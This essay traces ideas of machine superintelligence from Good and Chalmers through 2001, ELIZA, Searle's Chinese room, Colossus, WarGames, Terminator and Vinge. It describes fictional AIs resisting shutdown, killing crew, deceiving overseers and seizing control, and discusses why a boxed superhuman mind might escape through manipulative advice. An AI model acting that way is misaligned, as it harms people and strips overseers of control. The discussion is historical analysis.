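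Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point about the last invention outside science fiction, and he thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He was right that the idea had appeared mainly there. In 1932 Campbell had told the story of machines designing better machines, while the scientists who came closest to the idea had stopped short of it. Turing expected machines to outstrip us by learning and by talking to one another. In 1952 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a machine that could build others better adapted to their surroundings, but he didn't go on to describe a runaway process.

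Good also took an objection from a story, whose title and author he doesn't give, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought people could get round this by letting the machine improve itself with new equipment until nobody would recognise it. That deals with a machine that only wants to keep its job. But a machine might also refuse because it cares about its task and doesn't trust a successor to continue it. Changing itself beyond recognition carries the same risk, since it may end up wanting something else. Campbell's F-2 ran into this problem when it built a creature that promptly fired on it.

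### Language, meaning and lost documents

Most of the 1965 essay is about memory and meaning. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language with great ease, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. His proviso that the machine tell us how to control it depends on this ability.

Good explains meaning as a way of saving space. A telegraph relay receives a blurred pulse, identifies the intended pulse, and sends on a clean copy. Listeners do the same when they replace sounds with words, and again when they replace words with meanings, which is why we remember the sense of a passage for years but seldom its wording. If people could state each fact in 100 ways, he says, a brain that stored meanings instead of every wording would need a hundredth of the space for its facts. It would need a ten-thousandth of the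 links between them, because each link between two facts would otherwise need 100 × 100 versions.

Recalling a memory is, for Good, much like finding a document in a library. A reader offers some index terms, W₁ to Wₘ, and the system works out how probable it is that he wants document D. If the terms give independent information, then

log P(D | W₁ … Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ),

where I(D : W) is the logarithm of the factor by which the term W raises the probability of D. If a document starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each of two terms multiplies this by 20, the result is 0.4. A third such term would give 8, which is impossible for a probability. The rule breaks down because real terms overlap, and a reader who has asked for "heart" adds little by asking for "cardiac". A correct formula needs further quantities for pairs of terms, triples and so on. Good calculated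 that a vocabulary of 30,000 words already has 450 million pairs.

This was his reason for preferring an artificial neural network. He thought the brain handles combinations of up to six or seven items by storing each memory across a large group of nerve cells and letting these groups overlap. A similar network might learn meanings through reward and punishment, as a child does, so its designers wouldn't have to solve the problem of meaning first. Much of this later proved true of language models, though they learn mainly by predicting text. But Good believed that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape, because he thought nothing in a child's later development was as remarkable as its first grasp of objects and sounds. Language models became fluent without going through that stage.

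### How fast the runaway would be

Good's argument needs more than a machine that can design a better one. Suppose each improvement makes the next one harder to find. There would still be a sequence of better machines, but it might be too slow for anyone to call it an explosion. A simple equation shows how much depends on this:

dC/dt = k·Cʳ.

Here C is the capability of the machines, which starts at 1, and k is 0.1 a year, so capability starts out growing by 10 percent a year. The exponent r measures the returns to intelligence, or how much faster research goes when the researcher is more capable. A machine twice as capable makes progress about 1.4 times as fast if r is 0.5, twice as fast if r is 1, and four times as fast if r is 2. Solving the equation gives C = (1 + 0.05t)² for r = 0.5, C = e^(0.1t) for r = 1, and C = 1/(1 − 0.1t) for r = 2.

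| Returns | C after 5 years | C after 10 years | Years until C reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 180 |
| r = 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 46 |
| r = 2 | 2.00 | infinite | 9.9 |

After five years the three histories would look similar, and an observer with imperfect measurements might not be able to tell them apart. Five years later one of them has reached infinity. An explosion could therefore still follow steady progress, and a few years of rapid progress don't show that one is under way. With r = 0.5 the machines never stop improving, but they take 180 years to become a hundred times as capable as they were at the start.

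No real quantity becomes infinite, so in the last case the equation must stop applying before the tenth year. The equation also treats r as a constant, although returns might be high at first and then fall as the easy discoveries run out. And it assumes that research needs only intelligence, but even a brilliant designer has to wait for experiments, funding, and factories to make the chips. If these don't speed up, extra intelligence will speed up research less and less. An editor of the book in which Good's 1962 essay appeared raised a similar doubt in a note at the end. He thought that some problems, such as psychical research, might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

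Delays can slow an intelligence explosion even when returns are high. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late, as fragments of the split uranium atoms decayed. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean to argue by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. But waiting for new chip factories would slow an AI much as the late neutrons slowed the pile, while an AI that can improve by rewriting its own software would avoid that delay.

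He sets out three possibilities. Returns may be so poor that machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann are hardly worth building, because each added unit of effort achieves less than the one before. They may be about as good as those the world economy has had for decades, in which case machines would speed up growth gradually. Or they may be much better, because people have never been able to use the gains from their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster, as a machine could. To support the third possibility, Yudkowsky points out that evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain, though he admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution also didn't use the intelligence of apes to design people, so we can learn little about r from its record.

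### Chalmers's restatement and the objections

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument so that each step could be challenged separately. He uses AI for a machine of human-level intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one far more intelligent still. The premises are that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. Each holds "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a nuclear war gets in the way. "Before long" may mean within centuries, and "soon after" may mean within decades.

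Chalmers's second premise is a better answer to Bowden's joke than the one Good gave. Chalmers argues that people will get from AI to AI+ if they build AI by a method they can extend, such as writing a program they can keep improving. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend that method to produce superhuman children. So the argument depends on how people build the first AI, as well as on whether they can.

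For the last step he needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the generations take equal time, this growth is exponential, the case r = 1. For growth to be faster than exponential, the generations must also get shorter.

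Chalmers thinks the most promising way to resist his argument is to deny this thesis. A 10 percent gain might yield only 5 percent in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. The total gain would then level off at about 21 percent, so there would be an AI+ but never an AI++.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that returns do diminish. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that a leading circuit had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace with transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent. Instead, exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

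This is real evidence, but it depends partly on how we measure chess strength. Chess players usually use rating points, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. The comparison also doesn't show how far a machine could get by finding better methods, which require no extra transistors.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, a futurist think tank, that Chalmers had consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers can reply that he only needs to rank one machine above another. A ranking is enough for his first two premises, but not for the proportionality thesis, because it doesn't define what 10 percent more intelligence is. The growth equation has the same weakness, since the exponential growth in the table would become a straight line if we measured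 capability by the logarithm of C.

Good was therefore wrong to write "unquestionably". He gave a reason to expect better designers to build better machines, but the speed of improvement depends on a quantity he didn't estimate and nobody could then have measured. Researchers can learn about it only once machines do a substantial share of the research, and AI companies began looking for signs of this in the 2020s.

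### How the research reached Kubrick's film

Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke began work on *2001* in 1964. Kubrick wanted a computer that specialists would find believable, so he consulted Good and Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. The film came out in April 1968, and Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the screenplay, followed a few months later.

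In Clarke's book, both advisers appear by name: in the 1980s, Minsky and Good show how neural networks can grow by themselves to suit any programme of learning. Engineers therefore grow artificial brains much as human brains develop, and nobody will ever know in detail how a particular one works. One such brain is HAL 9000, who runs the spaceship *Discovery* and could easily pass Turing's test. He is recognisably the kind of machine Good had described, a trained network fluent in ordinary language.

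No real program of the time could talk like HAL. The essay *The Mind of the Machine* describes a program named Doctor that conducted psychiatric interviews, after which 60 percent of the patients refused to believe they had been talking to a machine. This result is better evidence about the patients than about the program, which only had to keep them talking about themselves.

Kubrick and Clarke left the intelligence explosion out of the film. HAL does not design other machines, and the vastly superior minds in the story belong to unseen beings who left black monoliths near the Earth and far out in the solar system. HAL's makers have a second 9000 computer on Earth, which is as good as he is and disagrees with him, and an astronaut can switch him off with a small hand tool. HAL is one of the most famous dangerous computers in cinema, but he is therefore not superintelligent. The film barely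 addresses whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

### Why HAL kills

In the film, two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake on the way to Jupiter while three others hibernate. HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The two men bring it in and find nothing wrong with it, and the computer on Earth agrees. HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where he can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting him, but he reads their lips through the window. He then kills Poole outside the ship, turns off the life support of the sleeping men, and refuses to let Bowman back in. He tells Bowman that he knows about the plan to disconnect him and that the mission is too important to risk. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory piece by piece, while HAL says he is afraid.

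A recorded message then reveals that the ship is following a signal from a monolith, and that HAL was the only one awake who had known. Kubrick leaves the audience to connect this with what has happened. He told Joseph Gelmis in an interview that HAL had an acute emotional crisis because he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility.

Clarke's novel is much more explicit about HAL's motives. HAL's makers built him to report information without distorting it, but the mission's planners ordered him to hide its purpose from Bowman and Poole, with whom he talked every day. The conflict wears him down like a neurosis. He begins to make mistakes, and his faulty reports about the antenna come from a wish he won't admit to himself, to cut the link with the people on Earth who monitor him. Then he learns that he may be disconnected. Because he has never slept, he doesn't know that he could wake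 up again, so he takes disconnection for death. He decides to remove the people causing the trouble and complete the mission alone, as his orders allow in an extreme emergency.

HAL makes his false report before anyone has thought of switching him off, so the conflicting instructions can explain it but a wish to survive can't. The threat of disconnection then leads him to kill. Both versions of the story contain both causes, but the film leaves out most of the conflict between his instructions, and viewers mainly see a proud machine fighting for its life.

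The film is therefore nearer to an uprising story. An earlier story of this kind is Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1893), one of the early cases in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*. In Bierce's story, a chess-playing automaton strangles its maker for checkmating it. HAL also plays chess, but he beats Poole and bears him no grudge. His remark about the mission could also mean that he protects himself only to finish his task, as Williamson's humanoids protected their central brain. But audiences remember the scene in which Kubrick has HAL plead and say that he is frightened.

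The novel comes closer to depicting a misspecified goal, because the harm begins with what people told the machine to do. But HAL's false reports are symptoms of a breakdown, whereas a machine with a misspecified goal pursues it competently. He is more like Asimov's Speedy, caught between two instructions that he can't satisfy together, except that Speedy had a law about human life that outranked both. HAL's orders for an emergency are a better example of a misspecified goal. The planners wanted him to carry on if the crew could not, and they seem not to have considered that he might incapacitate the crew himself.

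## Missed forecasts and the two meanings of strong AI (1965–1990)

Kubrick and Clarke had HAL start work in the 1990s. When *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out, some leading researchers had expectations at least as bold. They were wrong, and by the mid-1970s most of the field had stopped giving dates. Searle introduced the term *strong AI* in 1980, and other people later used it for very capable machines. Films continued to show such machines after most researchers had stopped talking about them.

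### The bold forecasts

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in a grant application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing computers. They wrote only three sentences about self-improvement and didn't discuss where it might lead.

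Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His most famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960.

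Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because Simon also said which jobs people would keep. Simon relied on the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which a firm gives machines the tasks where their advantage over people is greatest and leaves the rest to people, even if machines could do everything better. He expected people to go on operating earth-moving equipment, doing rough manual work and serving customers face to face. But this qualifies the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests, because Simon still said machines would be able to do all the work by 1980, even though he didn't expect them to be doing it.

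The boldest forecast may have been invented. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more likely.

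Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot, said that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. However, Minsky himself had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

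Most of his colleagues were more cautious. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take longer. By then, Good had moved his own date from 1978 to about 1994.

### Whether experts forecast better than others

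Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They judged 62 of these to be by experts and compared them with the other 33. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34 percent of the expert predictions and 39 percent of the others. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts had added nothing.

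This comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person justified the prediction, in which "expert authority" seems to have meant either an expert's bare intuition or a layman's appeal to experts. Several people, including Good, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong then classified the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

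| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on general intelligence seem to have expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. This difference doesn't show who forecast better, because most of the predicted dates still lay in the future.

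Armstrong and Sotala had another reason for distrusting experts, which the mistake doesn't affect. Experts do well at tasks where they soon find out whether they were right. A chess player learns within hours that a plan was bad, while someone who forecasts AI may wait decades to find out. The forecasts also differ so widely, often by fifty years, that many of them must be badly wrong.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same collection, without duplicates and doubtful entries, and contains 65 predictions. The median prediction put AI 30 years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it sooner than that. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent. The early optimism was therefore probably real, though six is a very small sample. AI Impacts also found that people who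 volunteer predictions in public tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. The same bias would explain why Simon and Minsky are so much better remembered than the cautious majority of 1972.

### Lighthill and the retreat from general intelligence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that programs did well only on tasks that somebody could reduce to explicit rules, and that people mostly don't think by following such rules. He compared the optimists' claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and says he is getting closer to the moon. Researchers barely responded to the report. Muehlhauser expected to find it unconvincing but judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s.

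AI researchers had to answer Sir James Lighthill because he was advising Britain's Science Research Council, which funded them. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, and the council had asked him for an outsider's view of the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey opens the volume by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) known as the *Lighthill Report*.

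Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. Category B was the building of robots, by which he meant devices that imitate human abilities without doing anything useful. Researchers defended it as a bridge between the other two. Lighthill thought category B had been even more disappointing than A and C, and that without it there was no single field of AI.

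He also suspected that stories were part of the reason researchers built robots. He noted that robots had been prominent in literature from medieval fantasies through *Frankenstein* to modern science fiction, and asked how far scientists were "in duty bound to minister to the public's general penchant for robots". He was guessing at the researchers' motives.

McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main subject, which was how any solver, human or machine, can represent information and use it to solve a problem. A person and a computer both have to look ahead to play chess, for example. Lighthill had also emphasized the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans, so it can't try them all. McCarthy said AI researchers had known about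 this problem from the beginning and that much of their work was finding ways around it.

He conceded a good deal, though. Too many researchers, he said, got a computer to do something new and reported it without explaining how the program worked. He wished that inventors of general schemes for intelligence would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He also mentioned a bet, which he later lost, that would cost him £250 if chess programs didn't rise above the level of an experienced amateur by 1978.

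A later introduction to the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. In the United States, the government had stopped paying for machine translation after a discouraging review in 1966, and Congress now wanted military research money to go to projects with a military use. Jansen (2022) writes in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* that researchers in these lean periods tended to avoid the name AI and wrote of pattern recognition, machine learning or knowledge-based systems instead.

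Researchers said little about general intelligence even after the money came back, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. By the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task. One such system, R1, worked out the parts needed for each customer's computer and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But the collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. He found that older researchers remembered the promises of the 1960s and warned younger ones against repeating them. At a meeting in 1984 some of the older researchers coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared would follow the boom.

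### ELIZA and what Weizenbaum made of it

While other researchers struggled to make programs understand language, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT showed in 1966 how well a program could converse without understanding it. His program, ELIZA, followed scripts of patterns, and in the most famous one, DOCTOR, it played a psychotherapist.

ELIZA searched each sentence a user typed for keywords and chose the one Weizenbaum had ranked highest. It then tried to match the sentence to a pattern for that keyword. One pattern for "you" consisted of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The sentence "It seems that you hate me" fits this pattern, with "hate" between the two pronouns. ELIZA put that word into a template and printed "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

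In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman types that men are all alike. "Alike" is a keyword, and ELIZA prints "In what way". She complains that they are "always bugging us" about something, and the keyword "always" makes ELIZA print a request for a specific example. She answers, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," and ELIZA prints "Your boyfriend made you come here". The program has only swapped the pronouns, but a therapist might say the same thing to keep her talking. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason.

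Users confided in the program. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. People objected when he proposed to record their conversations. Some psychiatrists hoped that similar programs would treat hundreds of patients an hour. Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His evidence was a handful of anecdotes. The secretary's request shows that she had typed something private, but people also write private things in diaries, so it doesn't show that she took the program for a person. Still, he was right to be concerned, because users later took far more fluent chatbots for people.

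In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain jobs, even if computers can do them. His examples were the judge and the therapist, whose work he thought required respect and understanding that come from living a human life. McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question monstrous, and McCarthy reviewed the book as moralistic and incoherent. They were partly addressing different questions. A better program would support McCarthy's position on what computers can do, but it wouldn't show that people should let one pass sentence. Weizenbaum's argument, however, offered little answer to a defendant who would get a fairer hearing from a machine.

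He also returned to Wiener's worry that people would not understand their machines in time. He thought this had already happened with large programs that many people had patched over the years. No one could explain their decisions any more, so no one felt responsible for them.

### Searle's Chinese room

ELIZA's users credited it with understanding, though it only matched patterns. John Searle of the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether any program could understand. His example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a set of programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no. The answer isn't in the story, but the program can work it out from a stored outline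 of what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle distinguished two views of such work. *Weak AI* is the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind, one that lets psychologists state their theories exactly and test them. Searle did not object to this view. *Strong AI* is the view that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, that it literally understands the stories, and that its program explains how people understand them.

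He then imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are meaningless shapes to him. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its shapes to those in the first, and finally a third batch with rules that tell him which shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the first batch is an outline of how restaurants work, the second is a story, the third is a set of questions, and the shapes he hands back are answers. He becomes so quick, and the rules are so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

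Searle says he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Yet he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, since a computer also handles symbols by their form alone. If running the program doesn't give him understanding, it isn't enough to give a computer understanding either. Searle still held that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine. In his view, the brain thinks because of its particular causal powers, which a program on its own doesn't have.

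Berkeley critics made what Searle called the *systems reply*. They argued that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the piles of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

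This answer is weaker than it looks, because a man who has memorised the rules might be running a second mind that answers in Chinese and that he has no access to. If we ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, we hear only from the first mind. Searle thought the idea absurd, and it is certainly strange. But a person can understand English even though no single neuron does, so the critics can fairly ask why the man's failure to understand Chinese should show that nothing in the system understands it.

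The *robot reply*, which Searle attributed to Yale, is that the program lacks any contact with the world. If the computer were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbol for a hamburger would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle replied that this already gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. He also thought the robot didn't help, because he could sit in a room inside it, receiving some symbols from the camera and handing out others that move the arms, without knowing that he was doing either. This second answer again relies on the ignorance of the man in the room, so anyone who accepts the systems reply will reject it too.

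No experiment could settle this. Armstrong and Sotala point out that even a machine with perfectly human behaviour would not affect the argument, since Searle assumes perfect answers from the start. They do derive one modest prediction from it. If it is easier to seem conscious when one is conscious, someone who accepts Searle's argument should expect a machine made from modified human brains to seem conscious before a purely programmed one does.

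### From a claim about minds to a claim about ability

Strong AI in Searle's sense is a claim, so nobody can build it. But people soon used the term for a machine. Grace begins by asking when strong AI, meaning AI of human-level ability, will arrive. Jansen counts the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997 as a victory for "strong" AI, although Deep Blue could only play chess. The meaning of *weak AI* also changed, from a way of studying the mind to a program that does one specific task. The adjectives probably encouraged these changes, because "strong" suggests a powerful machine to anyone who hasn't read Searle.

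The change matters because people can mistake an argument against minds in machines for an argument against dangerous machines. If the Chinese symbols leaving Searle's room were orders to a missile base, the missiles would launch even though he didn't know what the symbols meant. Wiener's bottle factory would bankrupt its owner whether or not the machine running it understood what a bottle was. Whether a machine understands may determine whether we can wrong it or blame it, but to judge how dangerous it is, we need to know what it will do.

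Dreyfus's argument is relevant to the danger of an uprising. He held that programs of the 1960s kind couldn't cope with ordinary situations, and a machine that can't cope can't carry out much of a plan. Searle granted that the machine could be competent. His argument at most rules out resentment, in the ordinary sense, as a motive for an uprising, but it still allows a machine without a mind to do everything a resentful one would do.

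### Machines in charge of the missiles

HAL ran a spaceship, but three other well-known computers in the fiction of these years controlled nuclear weapons. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States hands its missiles to a computer because a machine can't panic. Its designers seal it off to protect it from enemy tampering, which also prevents anyone else from changing it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, and the two demand to communicate. When the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until it is restored.

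Good had guessed in 1962 that an American and a Russian machine would meet and decide to connect, and he had found this reassuring. In Jones's story, however, the two machines take over the world. In the film, Colossus explains that its makers built it to prevent war and that it will now do so, destroying cities if people disobey. Its main motive is the task its makers gave it, which did not include keeping people in charge. But it also enjoys command and has plans for larger machines, so it is not a pure case of a misspecified goal.

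A few months after the film, *Life* presented almost the same argument as fact. Darrach wrote that a computer might override its ethical instructions and that there need be "no question of computer malice". He quoted Minsky as saying that people couldn't simply unplug a machine that ran the economy or defended the country, because they would cut off their own supplies and leave themselves at the mercy of the Russians. If we were lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Given Darrach's record, these may not be Minsky's words, but they were a clearer statement of the problem of control than most researchers published in the next decade.

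In *WarGames* (1983), the Air Force finds in a drill that 22 percent of its missile crews won't launch, and replaces the crews with a computer that has learned strategy by playing war games. A teenager who breaks into it looking for video games starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The machine has no malice, but it sets out to win and doesn't know that the real missiles aren't part of the game. Wiener had used almost the same example in 1960, but the film ends more hopefully. The boy gets the machine to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner, and it applies the lesson to nuclear war just in time.

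*The Terminator* (1984) gives its machine the simplest motive and has had the most lasting influence on how people picture the subject. It is an uprising story in which the machine acts to protect itself. Skynet, a computer that runs American defences, becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat, and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. A soldier from the future explains this in a few lines. He doesn't mention anyone trying to switch Skynet off, a detail the series added in the 1991 sequel. The killer robot that Skynet sends back in time, by contrast, has no pity or fear, wants nothing for itself, and only carries out its orders.

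By then a typical success in AI research was a program like R1, which made sure that customers got the right cables. Military funding kept AI research and science fiction in some contact. In 1983, the year *WarGames* was released, the Pentagon's research agency began a programme called Strategic Computing, which paid for a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Computer scientists who opposed the programme mostly feared that such systems would fail in a crisis, and few worried that the machines would be too clever. They had reason to fear failure, since in 1979 a training tape had shown American air defence staff a Soviet attack that wasn't happening.

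A few people on the edge of the field kept the older idea of machines that outgrow their makers. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the writer Paul Ford names the novelist Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the engineer Ray Kurzweil as carrying it through the 1980s and 1990s. Moravec had made two of the three forecasts that Muehlhauser found for the two decades after 1971. He based them on the growth of computing power, which had continued through the disappointments of the 1970s. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a personal computer to match the human brain by about 2030.

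## From the singularity to research on superintelligence (1981–2015)

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. When Vinge tried to write about a human with a similar advantage, Campbell, who still edited the magazine, rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it. A novelist can describe a mind faster than his own, but he can't work out what a much better one would think of. Vinge later argued that the same difficulty applies to predicting the real future.

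### Vinge's novella and his NASA paper

In *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world and hide their legal names, because anyone who learns a hacker's name has power over him. The government has learned the name of one hacker, Roger Pollack, and forces him to hunt the Mailman, a newcomer who takes a day or more to answer a message. Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, beat the Mailman by seizing so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become more than human. Erythrina then explains that the Mailman was a program. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* recounts that the National Security Agency designed it to sit in a network and gather data, then cancelled the project but left behind code that grew with the networks it ran on. The Mailman's conquest more or less continues the job its makers gave it, and it has no grudge against anyone.

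In January 1983 Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni* that the creation of minds greater than ours would be a kind of *singularity*, as impenetrable to us as the centre of a black hole. He made the full argument in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer; a large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up"; people might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. *True Names* had already used the second and third of these.

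Vinge credited Good with the idea of a runaway and added an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests ideas by letting animals live or die, while people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to speed up the testing by a similar factor, so that changes people had thought were a million years away might happen within a century. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent three decades promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

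He based the dates largely on the growth of computing power, which was a weaker basis than it looked because estimates of the power needed varied widely. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain's power, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing the smaller gap takes 15 years and closing the larger one takes 50, until 2042. Vinge also acknowledged that hardware progress might level off, or that Searle might be right about minds, in which case nothing would ever "wake up".

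Vinge died in 2024, before his forecast had been confirmed or refuted. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) cites a forecasting group's estimate that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027.

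Vinge suggested that science fiction writers were the first to feel the effect of the singularity. When they tried to extrapolate technology, they increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even an empire within the solar system seemed to belong to a time they couldn't describe. Vinge was mostly describing his own experience, and many other writers kept writing about galactic empires. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he solved the problem by inventing a galaxy whose physical laws prevent superintelligence in the regions where most of his characters live.

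The paper also cited a Greg Bear story for how fast the change might come, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* for a law against thinking machines. That winter the *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly altered version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). It leaves out both references and a passage about Asimov, but the argument reads much the same without them.

### Why he thought cages and rules would fail

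The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge disagreed, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every minute that passed outside, the prisoner would have almost two years to think. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually give the masters "helpful advice" that also set him free. He called a mind that was superhuman only in speed "weakly superhuman", and thought a strongly superhuman one would be even harder to confine. To illustrate the difference, he said that a dog wouldn't reach a human insight even if its mind ran at high speed for a thousand years.

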